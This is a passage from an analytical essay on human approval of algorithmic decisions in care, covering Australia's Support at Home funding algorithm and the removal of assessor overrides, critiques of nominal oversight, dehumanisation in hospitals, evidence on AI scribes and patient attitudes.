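That reply works for a tool that helps doctors look, but less well for approval before action, where the approver has to notice when the software is wrong. An approver who can find only what the software has already flagged adds nothing to it. Patients also seem to want more from an approver. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary, while endoscopists themselves worried about becoming dependent on AI.

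Pilots face a similar problem, because a reliable autopilot leaves them little practice for the moment when it fails. A hospital could schedule regular sessions without AI and track each department's detection rate in them. Some patients would then miss the benefit of the software, so the sessions should be no more frequent than necessary, and simulated cases could replace some of them. New doctors may need more practice without AI, because someone who trains with it from the first day might never acquire the skill. A before-and-after study of experienced doctors can't detect that.

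### Ben Green's objection

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can do harm. He argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies require. Yet the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person can be blamed instead of the agency that chose the system.

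Green was writing about governments, but the argument applies equally to an insurer or a hospital. Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly think that human oversight in health care works more as symbolic reassurance than as protection. They add that a single reviewer, whom the rules treat as neutral, is badly placed to notice harm to people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* warns that a nominal checkpoint may keep an organisation compliant without much changing the algorithm's influence.

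Cigna's defence is close to what Green describes. The company cited the doctors who used PxDx as proof that a medical director had made each decision. The judge did not accept that argument, which suggests that a signature won't always protect an institution, though it took a lawsuit to establish this.

Green doesn't rule out human involvement in these decisions, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it. AMIA similarly asks US policymakers to test how people and AI work together in patient care, including the burden on clinicians.

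A hospital could run such a test before the software affects any patient. It would give past cases and planted errors to the people who will do the approving, have them work at the pace the job will require, and decide in advance what result is good enough. Suppose the hospital will tolerate no more than 10 uncaught errors per 1,000 recommendations. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, approvers have to catch at least 80% of its errors. If they catch only half, the hospital shouldn't go ahead unless the software is wrong no more than 2% of the time. It would also need to repeat the test later, because staff who know they are in a trial are likely to be more careful than on an ordinary night shift.

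Testing answers Green's objection about whether oversight works, but not about whether the system should exist. A council might buy software to reduce its spending on home care, and find that approvers catch 95% of the cases where the software departs from the council's criteria. If the criteria leave people without enough help, those approvers will still sign inadequate care packages, however carefully they read each file.

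## What happens in social care when staff can, or cannot, overrule the algorithm?

Since November 2025, an algorithm has set the level of government funding that older Australians get for care at home. A trained assessor interviews each person and records the answers. If the assessor thinks the algorithm's funding level is wrong, neither the assessor nor anyone else who has met the person can change it.

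The programme is called Support at Home. At the end of June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages of care, and over 106,000 were waiting for the level of help the government had already approved for them, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC News story.

### How the algorithm sets the funding

The assessor completes the Integrated Assessment Tool, a structured digital questionnaire about the person's physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. One algorithm turns the answers into a funding level. Another puts the person in a priority category, which affects how long they wait. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes the tool as rules-based, so an assessor could in principle trace a result back to the answers. But the government did not publish information about the funding algorithm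 until 6 October 2026, eleven months after it came into use.

Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* gives the lowest of the eight funding levels as A$10,731 a year and the highest as A$78,106, an average step of about A$9,600. The steps are uneven, so a mistake of one level can raise or lower a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. At an illustrative A$100 an hour, the average step would pay for nearly two hours of help a week.

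A low priority category can do as much harm as a low funding level. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* describes a family's complaint about the wait given to their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease. The system made her wait ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. Someone whose illness is getting worse may need a different level of care by the time the money arrives.

The level numbers can also mislead families. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes a person with a brain tumour who was on Level 3 under the old system and got Level 3 again on reassessment. The old system had four levels and the new one has eight, so the same number now meant much less support. The petitioner, who is the person's partner, says they will have to give up physiotherapy. This is one family's account, and the petition doesn't include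 the assessment.

The article in Hindustan Times also criticises how the designers linked answers to money. The best method would be to assess many people, record what care they turned out to need, and check whether that care led to good results. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with a given set of answers would need, and experts can disagree.

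The questionnaire combines 11 separately validated tools, each with its own error rate. If each tool were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right in only about 57% of assessments. A questionnaire built entirely from good tests can therefore still contain at least one error for many people. The share of people who get the right funding could be higher than 57%, because many errors would be too small to change the funding level and some would cancel out.

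### Who makes the decision on paper

Australian law assigns these decisions to officials called assessment delegates, not to software. An internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law, explains that delegates approve a person's access to services under section 65 of the Aged Care Act and decide the funding level under section 78. But they must decide the level by the methods prescribed in the rules, and for Support at Home that method is the algorithm.

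Legally, a person makes the decision, but only one decision is available to them. This is worse than the nominal reviews at insurers, where a doctor who signs without reading the file could have read it and refused. An Australian delegate who studies every answer for an hour and concludes that the level is far too low must still issue it. In the formula *n* × *r* × *t*, the share of noticed errors that the approver refuses (*r*) is zero, so noticing more errors makes no difference.

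Staff still have some influence. Assessors choose how to record what they see and hear, and they can correct an answer they entered wrongly. They also help prepare the support plan and approve some services, within the limits set by the algorithm's result. These powers do not help when every answer is accurate but the result is still wrong.

### How the override disappeared

Assessors were originally going to be able to override the algorithm. According to the Aged Care Guide, it emerged at Senate estimates, the hearings where senators question officials, that the government had consulted neither care providers nor consumer advocates before removing this function. Hindustan Times reports that the government removed it against expert advice. Lynda Henderson, who helped to design the system, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

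According to the petition, emails released under freedom of information law show that the department warned the aged care minister, Sam Rae, three days before the launch that assessors would have no power to overrule the tool. The petition opposes his policy, so it isn't the best source for this claim.

Political objections soon followed. On 9 February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan, a doctor, asked Rae in Parliament whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). She was referring to Robodebt, an earlier government scheme that calculated welfare debts automatically and got many of them wrong. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, made the same comparison. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties later signed an open letter calling for human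 oversight to return.

The comparison with Robodebt is fair in that both systems lacked a human check, but it is less fair about the kind of mistake. People could in principle use payslips to disprove a Robodebt debt, whereas no document can prove that a woman with early dementia belongs on Level 5.

### The case for a binding formula

The government removed the override because it wanted consistency. The department argues that a standard method shares out limited aged care money consistently and fairly. Two widows, one in Perth and one in Hobart, might have the same arthritis and the same stairs, but if the Perth assessor is generous and the Hobart assessor is strict, the Perth widow gets thousands of dollars more a year for no good reason. That also leaves less for the more than 100,000 people waiting for the same pool of money. Confident, articulate families would probably also be better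 at talking an assessor into an override.

 Saying that assessors are professionals doesn't answer that argument, because professionals disagree too, as the intensive care physicians in London did over doses.

The weakness is in the step before the formula, when assessors record a person's needs. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department blamed human assessors for incorrect results. Ryan replied that the department had "missed the point". The department may well be right about some cases, since a formula can't do better than the answers it receives. But the formula ensures only that identical answers get the same result. If assessors record the same needs differently, the two widows can still end up on different levels.

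Banning overrides may even make assessors' answers less reliable. An assessor who expects a man to get too little support could describe his memory as slightly worse than it is. This would have the same effect as an override, but no reason would be on file and auditors could not count it.

Consistency also doesn't help people whose needs the rules consistently underrate. The Hindustan Times article suggests that the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would, because it underestimates cognitive, safety and complex care needs. If so, everyone with those needs loses out in the same way, and comparing their funding would not reveal the problem.

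### What happened to requests for review

An older person who disagrees with the result can ask for a review. About 800 people did so in the system's first months. Requests to the Older Persons Advocacy Network for information and advocacy rose by 50% over three months.

The Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests:

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer upheld the original decision | 92 | 17% |
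| Reviewer changed the decision or set it aside | 132 | 24% |
| Person withdrew the request | 215 | 40% |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Reviewers changed or set aside 132 of the 224 decisions they ruled on, or 59%. This high rate can't be applied to all decisions, because the people who ask for a review are those with most reason to think there was a mistake. The 800 requests were also few compared with the likely number of decisions, since the department says assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25.

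The figures also don't separate two kinds of error. A reviewer may have found that an assessor entered something wrongly, which would support the department's explanation, or that the answers were right but the level was wrong. The first kind of error calls for better training for assessors, and the second for better rules.

The 215 withdrawals are the hardest to interpret. Some people may have withdrawn because their problem was solved informally. Others may have given up because the process can be cumbersome and stressful, and families often don't know how the tool reached its result.

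### The Ombudsman's findings

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about the federal government, opened an investigation into aged care assessments. People disagreed from the start about whether it covered the algorithm. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that he was examining complaints about the assessment system and not the algorithm itself, a distinction critics found absurd. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) described the investigation as covering the use of the tool, and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review.

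Anderson published his report on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports his main conclusion, that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The law gave assessors no authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate. Public information didn't adequately explain how answers became results, and he called the tool a "technological black box". He welcomed the 6 October release but said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce an assessment.

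He also found that the department hadn't followed two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt. One was to give people affected by automated decisions a plain-language explanation and a way to seek review, and to let the public see the business rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying that the department "did not, and may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created. He thought a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent. Consistency was the reason for removing the override, so that finding damages the government's case more than a complaint that the system was unkind would.

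The report helps to settle a dispute about testing. According to evidence at Senate estimates, nobody had trialled the algorithm before the launch. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and the 2024–25 assessments it had used to adjust the algorithm. Anderson found that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which retells a report in The Guardian, adds that there was no meaningful consultation on the current model. Both sides' claims therefore had some basis, but the version that now binds assessors hadn't been through those trials.

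Anderson's findings show that the department ran the system badly and couldn't justify confidence in it. He didn't measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy, so his findings don't establish how often it gets a case wrong. He recommended an independent clinical evaluation.

He also found that the department hadn't checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications required for the job, and hadn't enforced the quality controls in its contracts with the organisations that employ them. Those contracts are worth A$1.5 billion over five years, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system*. The argument for letting assessors overrule the tool rests on their clinical judgement, so the government would have to verify that they are qualified to exercise it.

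### The government's reply

The government made its first concession in July, before the report came out, when it announced that assessors could refer results they thought wrong to the department. According to the headline of SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026), this did not quell the anger. On 16 October the government announced a stronger review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the system sets funding and priority, and expects to publish the results in the first half of 2027.

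Anderson's central recommendation was to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to its narrower escalation process. Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, accepted that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right" and promised to consider the report carefully.

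The opposition wants to go further. Its aged care spokeswoman, Senator Anne Ruston, introduced a bill that would let assessors change a result they consider inaccurate in their clinical judgement. According to HelloCare (2026), the bill would also require notices to older people to explain how the tool had contributed to the decision, and would let anyone assessed since November 2025 ask for a reassessment. According to the petition, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

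### The Senate's interim report

A Senate committee has been examining the whole programme, including prices, co-payments and the effect on hospitals. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's submission, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), also raised problems with the programme's design and administration and argued for a "preventive reset".

In its interim report of November 2026, the committee made 19 recommendations. It urged the government to change the law immediately so that a person can intervene at the point of assessment. HeadTopics reports that senators thought the two algorithms often underestimated people's needs. The committee also wanted the department to review co-payments, which range from 5% to 80% of the cost of services and may discourage people from getting help in time. Labor's senators reserved their views for the final report, and the inquiry now runs until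 November 2027.

Much of the political argument is about the waiting list. More than 6,400 people died while waiting for their funding, according to data cited in coverage of the interim report. Those deaths cannot all be blamed on the algorithm, and an override might not have prevented them. The petition cites a television investigation that counted more than 4,800 such deaths in 2024–25, before the algorithm was introduced. In October 2025, a month before the launch, about 113,150 people were waiting just for an assessment, and the average wait was 53.5 days.

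Overriding a person's priority category can move them up the queue, but everyone they pass then waits longer. Only more money or more carers would shorten the queue. The MP Rebekha Sharkie told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. Rae blamed providers' limited capacity, but an industry body said the sector could have served another 30,000 people.

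### Override or escalation?

The government's escalation route and the Ombudsman's override would both put a person back into the decision, but they differ in who that person is and what that person knows.

| | Override at the assessment | Escalation to the department |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The assessor or delegate | The department |
| Evidence | The answers, and what the assessor saw and heard | Whatever the assessor sends |
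| Speed | Before the result takes effect | After a referral and a wait |
| Cases covered | Any result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests | Complex or exceptional cases |
| Main danger | Different assessors apply different standards | Ordinary mistakes never qualify |

The evidence available to the decision-maker matters most. An assessor can describe in a referral what she noticed in the home, but only if she has time and realises that it is important. The department's official then sees only the file, as an insurer's reviewer does. The same problem could arise under the Ombudsman's proposal if the delegate is not the assessor who made the visit, so the law would need to ensure that the assessor's opinion reaches the delegate.

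How quickly the department can decide referrals depends on how many it receives. If assessors referred 10% of 200,000 assessments a year, and each referral took an official two hours, there would be about 400 referrals a week, or 800 hours of work, enough for 21 full-time staff. If the department hired only five, the queue would grow every week, and older people would stay on the lower level while they waited. The department could keep up by defining "exceptional" very strictly, but that would exclude people who were placed just one level too low. Anderson doubted that the July version of the route was sufficient.

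Escalation has one advantage, which is that officials who see referrals from the whole country could notice that the tool underrates, for example, people with Parkinson's disease, and change the rule for everyone. But the department could learn the same thing from a log of overrides, provided that assessors had to record the original level, the new one and the reason. The Ombudsman found, however, that the department didn't make enough use of complaints, a similar source of information, to detect faults.

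A sensible arrangement would let the assessor's override take effect at once. The department would check a sample afterwards, looking more closely at assessors who override far more or far less often than colleagues with similar clients. Assessors could still escalate cases when they are unsure.

### Would assessors use the power well?

The experiments on doctors and nurses are a reason for caution, because overrides make funding more accurate only if assessors correct more errors than they introduce. If the algorithm puts 100 people in every 1,000 on the wrong funding level and assessors correct half of those errors, the gain disappears once they move 50 of the other 900 people (about one in 18) to a wrong level.

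Assessors have an advantage over most of those reviewers because they have met the person and don't have to work from a written case. But nobody has established the algorithm's error rate, and there may be no agreed right level of funding to measure it against, so we can't yet say whether overrides would make funding more accurate on average. The stronger argument for overrides is that, whatever the error rate, it is hard to defend a system that forces a qualified assessor to issue a result she can see will leave someone unsafe.

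The government is probably also worried about cost, since assessors may find it easier to raise a client's level than to lower it. If overrides raised one in ten of the 390,000 people with packages by one average step between levels, the extra funding would be about A$375 million a year, which is only about a quarter of the underspend that Sharkie described. The estimate is rough, because people aren't spread evenly across the levels and many don't spend their full budget.

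An override can also reduce a person's support. Ruston's bill would let assessors vary a result they think is inaccurate, and nothing in that description limits them to increases. A family that loses A$9,600 a year will want reasons and a right of appeal, whether the cut came from the algorithm or from an assessor who overruled it.

The independent review could answer several of these questions with a fairly simple test, in which two qualified assessors separately visit the same few hundred people and choose a level before seeing the algorithm's. If the assessors usually agree with each other and disagree with the algorithm, the case for an override is strong. If they disagree with each other as often as with the algorithm, the government's worry about consistency is justified, and an override would need much tighter rules. Following the same people for a year would then show whether the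 assessors' or the algorithm's choices left them with enough help.

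## Can hospitals keep care safe without making it less human?

Australia's aged care assessors at least meet the people whose funding they help to set, but a hospital approver may never meet the patient. A doctor in another building can read the file, correctly agree with the software and sign. Under the approval rule, the patient then gets safe, correct treatment without ever meeting anyone who knows her or having anyone to talk to.

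### What dehumanisation means in medicine

Haque and Waytz (2012), in *Dehumanization in Medicine*, define dehumanisation as denying that another person has a distinctively human mind. They divide the mind into experience, the capacity for feelings such as pleasure and pain, and agency, the capacity to plan and choose. Staff who overlook patients' experience treat them like machines that need repair, while staff who overlook patients' agency treat them more like animals and don't ask their opinion.

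Todres, Galvin and Holloway (2009), in *The humanization of healthcare*, describe eight ways in which care can be more or less human. Three of them matter most for approval:

- A patient becomes a case when staff see only the group she belongs to, such as "hip fracture, lives alone".
- She loses her say when staff treat her as a passive recipient of whatever happens next.
- She goes unheard when staff care more about how she fits a diagnosis or a statistic than about what the illness is like for her. Todres and colleagues give the example of a doctor who breaks bad news from behind a computer and talks about the figures for the condition.

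Hospitals did all this before they had AI. Haque and Waytz begin their article with a nurse who types with her back to the patient while asking him to rate his pain from one to five. According to the review *Humanizing intensive care*, staff still refer to patients by their diagnosis or failing organ. For *Dehumanization of Hospitalized Patients and Self-Dehumanization by Health Professionals*, Lekka, Richardson and colleagues (2021) studied a public hospital in Greece. *Influence of medical humanization on patients' attribution in negative medical situations* summarises their work as showing that health professionals were more inclined than the general public to see patients as machines.

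Haque and Waytz blame dehumanisation mostly on the way hospitals work, not on cruel staff. They also think some dehumanisation is useful. A surgeon has to concentrate on an organ, and too much sympathy for the patient's pain could make that harder. In one study they cite, health workers who attributed more emotion to a terminally ill patient were also more exhausted and disillusioned with their jobs.

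*Dehumanization in organizational settings* disputes this. A doctor who has to cause pain could think about the suffering the treatment will relieve, without thinking any less of the patient. The link with exhaustion also doesn't show that the more detached workers gave good care. Even Haque and Waytz defend detachment only when it is brief and the task demands it. Detachment may be needed to search a scan for a tumour, but not to decide where an old woman will live.

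### What an approver's signature leaves out

Even if an approver catches every error, a patient can still feel treated like a case. Whether care feels human depends on things such as who talks to the patient and whether anything she says can change the plan. Care can also feel human without being safe, since a nurse who knows all about her patient's family can still give her the wrong dose.

A queue of recommendations may encourage dehumanisation. An approver may review dozens of cases in a shift, with each patient shown as one line in a list. The patient doesn't know who the approver is, which Haque and Waytz think weakens the approver's sense of personal responsibility. They cite an experiment by Redelmeier and Tversky in which doctors spent less time assessing problems and ordered fewer extra tests when they made decisions about groups of patients instead of individuals. But they admit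 that direct evidence linking anonymity to dehumanisation is scarce, and some of their argument about the distance that technology creates relies on comparisons with drone strikes and executions.

A risk score can also lead staff to give less weight to what the patient says. *Moral disengagement in psychiatric inpatient care for individuals who engage in self-injury* gives an invented example of a staff member thinking, "The risk profile matters more than the patient's individual story." The example doesn't show how common this attitude is, but an approver looking at a risk score could be tempted to think the same way.

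One experiment suggests that care can become safer and more humane at the same time. Researchers randomly assigned radiologists to read CT scans with or without a photograph of the patient's face. Haque and Waytz report that those who saw the photographs wrote longer reports, made more accurate diagnoses and expressed more empathy. A hospital could cheaply add the patient's photograph to the approver's screen.

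A hospital should test the use of patient photographs first. The experiment dates from 2008, and Haque and Waytz don't say how large the differences were. A photograph also shows the patient's race and age, and the same article cites evidence that Black patients with heart attacks are less likely to receive clot-dissolving drugs. A sentence about the patient's life, such as their home town, job or family, might have some of the same effect with less risk. Haque and Waytz want doctors to start each case discussion with one. "Retired bus driver, looks after his wife" takes two seconds to read, and it might prompt an approver to ask who will look after her while he is in hospital.

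### Does AI give staff more time for patients?

Many people hope that AI will make care more human by taking over the paperwork. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* describes the hoped-for result as "more meaningful time with patients". The best evidence comes from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. They don't recommend treatment, but the doctor has to check and approve the draft, which takes up some of the time they save.

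Scribes save clinicians a small amount of time. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who didn't, at five American academic health systems. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on notes, or one minute per patient for a doctor who sees 16 patients in that time. Their total time on the electronic record fell by only 13 minutes, so they may have spent part of the saved time on other computer work. At four of the five institutions, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so those who had one may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

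Clinicians used some of the time saved to see more people. In Rotenstein and colleagues' study, clinicians with a scribe had about half a visit more per week than those without one. The University of California, San Francisco reports 0.80 more visits a week and about $3,044 more revenue per physician each year, which it suggests could help to pay for the scribes. A hospital therefore has a financial reason to fill any time saved with extra appointments, which help the patients who get them but don't give anyone a longer conversation.

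For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) sat in on 169 consultations by nine doctors in Singapore, some with the scribe and some without. The doctors looked at the patient for 69.6% of the consultation without the scribe and 77.1% with it. Consultations didn't get longer. Based on the averages, doctors made eye contact for roughly 8.4 minutes instead of 8.0, or about 25 seconds more.

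This is the most direct evidence that a scribe can return a doctor's attention to the patient, but the test conditions were favourable. The doctors were experienced users who chose which clinic sessions would be observed, and they knew that someone was timing them. In a separate survey, 27 of 39 patients agreed that their doctor had focused on them more. The survey left out patients whom doctors judged unsuitable, such as those who had just received a poor prognosis, and a doctor's full attention probably matters most to these patients.

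Results from general practice are less hopeful. *Ambient scribe in general practice* also used observers, and found that the scribe cut documentation time by 42.7 seconds per consultation. But consultations took as long as before, and neither patients nor doctors thought communication had improved. The scribe's summaries often missed non-verbal cues, and notes recorded fewer symptoms than before. If a patient says "I'm managing" while close to tears, the note may record only that she is managing. Her doctor would have seen her distress, but a remote approver relying on the note would not know about it.

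Doctors may feel a change that these timings don't capture. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, one clinician said the scribe let them "forget paper, forget computer, forget everything". Another found time to joke with a patient about her career. But the patients were simulated, and the psychiatrists were describing their own impressions. The 17 family physicians in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* had a more mixed experience. They worded some remarks for the scribe as well as the patient, and later spent a fair amount of time tidying up its notes.

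### Less exhausted staff

Tired doctors can find it hard to be kind, so AI scribes might help patients by easing burnout, even if they save little time. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes* reports that among 263 clinicians in six health systems, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study compared the same people before and after, so it can't rule out other causes, such as the pleasure of getting a new tool.

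Lukac and colleagues' *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) is a better test, a randomised trial that assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working for two months. Physicians using a scribe called Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group. Those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot did not clearly save time, but their exhaustion scores fell by 0.32 points on a four-point scale, slightly more than the Nabla group's. This suggests that scribes relieve doctors partly by sparing them from remembering and typing while somebody talks. Physicians reported that both scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant mistakes.

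Another randomised trial bears more directly on dehumanisation. According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, scribes reduced clinicians' exhaustion and "interpersonal disengagement" (roughly, feeling cut off from other people at work) and saved about 22 minutes of documentation a day. Patients may well notice if their clinicians feel less cut off, but these results don't show how patients felt.

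The overall evidence on burnout is still weak. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, estimated the range of results likely at another hospital, and that range included no improvement. The review also describes individual studies in which AI for reading images and AI for sepsis alerts increased staff workload. Those tools are closer to the ones that need approval before action, so a hospital shouldn't assume they will save time because AI scribes do.

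### What patients say they want

Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024), in *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, asked people about staff and software deciding which patients should get scarce care. Participants in a qualitative study of 50 people and a quantitative study of 800 thought staff were more capable of feeling and of making their own choices, while software was more capable of deciding without bias or error.

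People who expect AI to be fair don't always want it to make the decision. In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, a survey of about 170 people, 82% thought AI was likely to make less biased decisions than humans. While 84.3% found AI acceptable in medicine generally, 69.2% found it acceptable for allocating livers. The difference may arise because giving a liver to one patient means refusing it to another.

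Parents are more cautious about their children. Of the 146 parents and carers in *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, 66% would want a doctor or nurse to check a child's scan even if AI were better at reading it. The wording of the question left out that a check can make results worse, and parents who knew this might answer differently. Nearly all the guardians interviewed in Turkey for *Qualitative study on ethics in paediatric Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome (SIRS) research* wanted a physician to decide and stressed talking face to face. One said that a doctor "can feel something by a touch", which neither an AI nor a doctor who approves its recommendations from a screen can do.

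*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* asked 596 people in Singapore to choose between hypothetical uses of AI that differed in six respects, and used their choices to work out how much each one mattered. Who was responsible for the decision carried the most weight, at 31.5%, followed by whether anyone could explain the recommendation, at 27.7%. The respondents liked AI that outperformed doctors, but cared more about explanations, human oversight and fairness.

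In *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services*, an Australian survey, respondents cared most about accuracy in every scenario and least about saving money. They may have treated accuracy as a minimum that any system should meet. They cared more about human contact when they imagined a chatbot that gives information than software that decides on unemployment benefits. For benefits, they cared more about explanations. So people don't necessarily want the most human contact where the stakes are highest, and a hospital that offers patients a sympathetic chat instead of an explanation may be giving them the wrong thing.

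In all these surveys and interviews, people were asked about AI in principle. Someone filling in a questionnaire can demand a human check without having to wait for it, whereas a patient in pain may prefer a quick answer from a machine to a doctor's appointment next month. The answers are therefore better evidence of what people expect from approval than of what they would choose as patients. In the American discussions described in *Community perspectives on health AI*, participants wanted a person to catch mistakes, and they also wanted human relationships and a final say for the patient. An approver who signs off remotely can meet only the first of those expectations.

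### When patients prefer the chatbot

Patients who have used medical chatbots often respond well to them, as in the trials of PreA and of the outpatient chatbot with a nurse on standby. They can have good reasons to, because a chatbot doesn't rush or interrupt them, and someone who has always had three-minute appointments may feel heard for the first time. If a chatbot asks how a patient is coping when a tired doctor never does, it has improved the patient's care in one of the ways that Todres and colleagues describe.

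But a rating of a conversation doesn't show whether anyone used what the patient said, or whether she influenced the decision. Suppose a chatbot tells a man, warmly and patiently, that his home care will fall from 20 hours to 14, and he gives it five stars for kindness. If the chatbot can't change the figure or reach somebody who can, he has had no say in the decision. Good ratings could even hide this problem, because a polite refusal probably produces fewer complaints than a rude one.

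### An older patient's discharge

In an invented case, an 84-year-old woman is recovering in hospital from a broken hip. She lives alone, has fallen twice this year, scored poorly on a memory test and needs help to wash. The hospital's software recommends discharging her to a nursing home, and a doctor must approve the move before anyone arranges it. The table compares two ways of handling this approval.

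| | Approval from the screen | Approval after a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Approver's time | 5 minutes with the file | 30 minutes: 5 with the file, 15 with the patient and 10 on the phone to her daughter |
| What the approver learns | Her falls, her memory score, her need for help and the fact that she lives alone | Also that she took the memory test without her hearing aid, that she tripped on a rug which has since gone, and that her daughter could stay for a month |
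| What can change | The approver can accept, refuse or ask for more information | Staff can repeat the memory test and plan a month at home with carers, or a trial stay in a nursing home near her daughter |
| What the patient knows afterwards | Where she is going | Why, who decided, and how to object |

The doctor who used only the screen was careful. Everything in the file pointed towards a nursing home, and another careful doctor with the same file would probably have agreed. But the file didn't mention the hearing aid or the rug. A conversation can bring out such details, so it is a safety check as well as a courtesy.

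The conversation could just as easily confirm the recommendation. Her daughter might say in private that her mother has twice left the gas on, and that she herself can't cope any longer. The patient would then still go to a nursing home, but she could help choose which one and bring her own armchair. Todres and colleagues list "dislocation", the loss of a sense of place, as a form of dehumanisation, and a patient who understands why she has to move may find it easier to bear. If she would rather risk another fall than leave her home, that is a judgement about her own life, and the approver needs to hear it from her, not only from her daughter.

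The timing of the conversation matters too. If staff have already booked the nursing home when the doctor talks to the patient, the doctor is only telling her about a decision already made. She may sense, correctly, that her answers make no difference.

The extra 25 minutes are a serious drawback. Ten such recommendations a week would take a little over four more hours of a doctor's time. At Rotenstein and colleagues' figure of 13 minutes saved per eight scheduled hours, a full-time clinician would save about 67 minutes a week, so four clinicians would save roughly enough to cover it. That assumes that scribes save as much time on a ward as they did in outpatient clinics, and that managers don't use the time for extra appointments. Patients also occupy a bed while they wait for the conversation.

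Hospitals could save the approver's time by having a ward nurse who already knows the patient talk to the family and then brief the approver. The nurse may know more about the patient than any doctor could learn in 15 minutes. But the approver would hear only a summary, and the patient couldn't question the person who decides. This seems a reasonable compromise if the nurse can hold up the discharge until the approver has answered her concerns.

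Since the case is invented, it can't show how often talking to the patient would change the decision. A hospital could find out by having approvers record a provisional decision from the file, then speak to the patient and record a final one. If 30 of the first 100 decisions changed, the conversations would clearly be affecting care. If only one changed, the hospital might still want the conversations for the patient's sake, but someone other than the approver could hold them.

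### What a hospital can measure

A hospital that counts only errors will tend to improve only its error rate. The example suggests several other things to check, and some failures are easy to count. However, *A lifeworld theory-led action research process for humanizing services* warns that the eight dimensions of humane care aren't a checklist, and a hospital could pass every check below and still treat people coldly.

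The first is whether a particular person tells the patient about the decision before it takes effect. The hospital can name that person in the record, then ask a sample of patients the next day who told them and whether they knew that software had contributed to the decision. If half of them can't say, there is a problem, even if the record is complete.

Patients should also get a reason specific enough to dispute, such as "You need two people to help you out of bed, and we can't arrange that at your home". An auditor can check this by reading 50 discharge letters and counting how many would make just as much sense with another patient's name at the top.

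A patient who disagrees with an action needs to reach someone with the power to pause it. Many hospitals could print a telephone number on the letter without checking that it works. To test it, staff should ring the number on a Friday afternoon and record how long it takes to reach a person who can stop a Monday discharge. A chatbot may answer first if it passes the call on when the caller asks.

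Hospitals need to protect time for conversation in the rota, because it is the easiest thing to cut when the ward is busy. The recorded length of a conversation is easy to fake, so it is more useful to count how many conversations took place before the approver decided, and how many changed the plan, even in a small way such as a later discharge date.

The hospital should then ask patients about their experience and compare the answers with its error rates on each ward. "Did anyone ask what mattered to you before the decision?" is a better question than "Were you satisfied?", since people can be satisfied with a pleasant conversation that changed nothing. To have a good chance of noticing a fall from 60% to 50% in the share who answer yes, the hospital needs nearly 400 replies before it introduces the software and as many afterwards. It also needs to include people who are easy to leave out,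 such as patients with dementia, those who have just had bad news and those who don't speak the local language. If necessary, it can ask their families.

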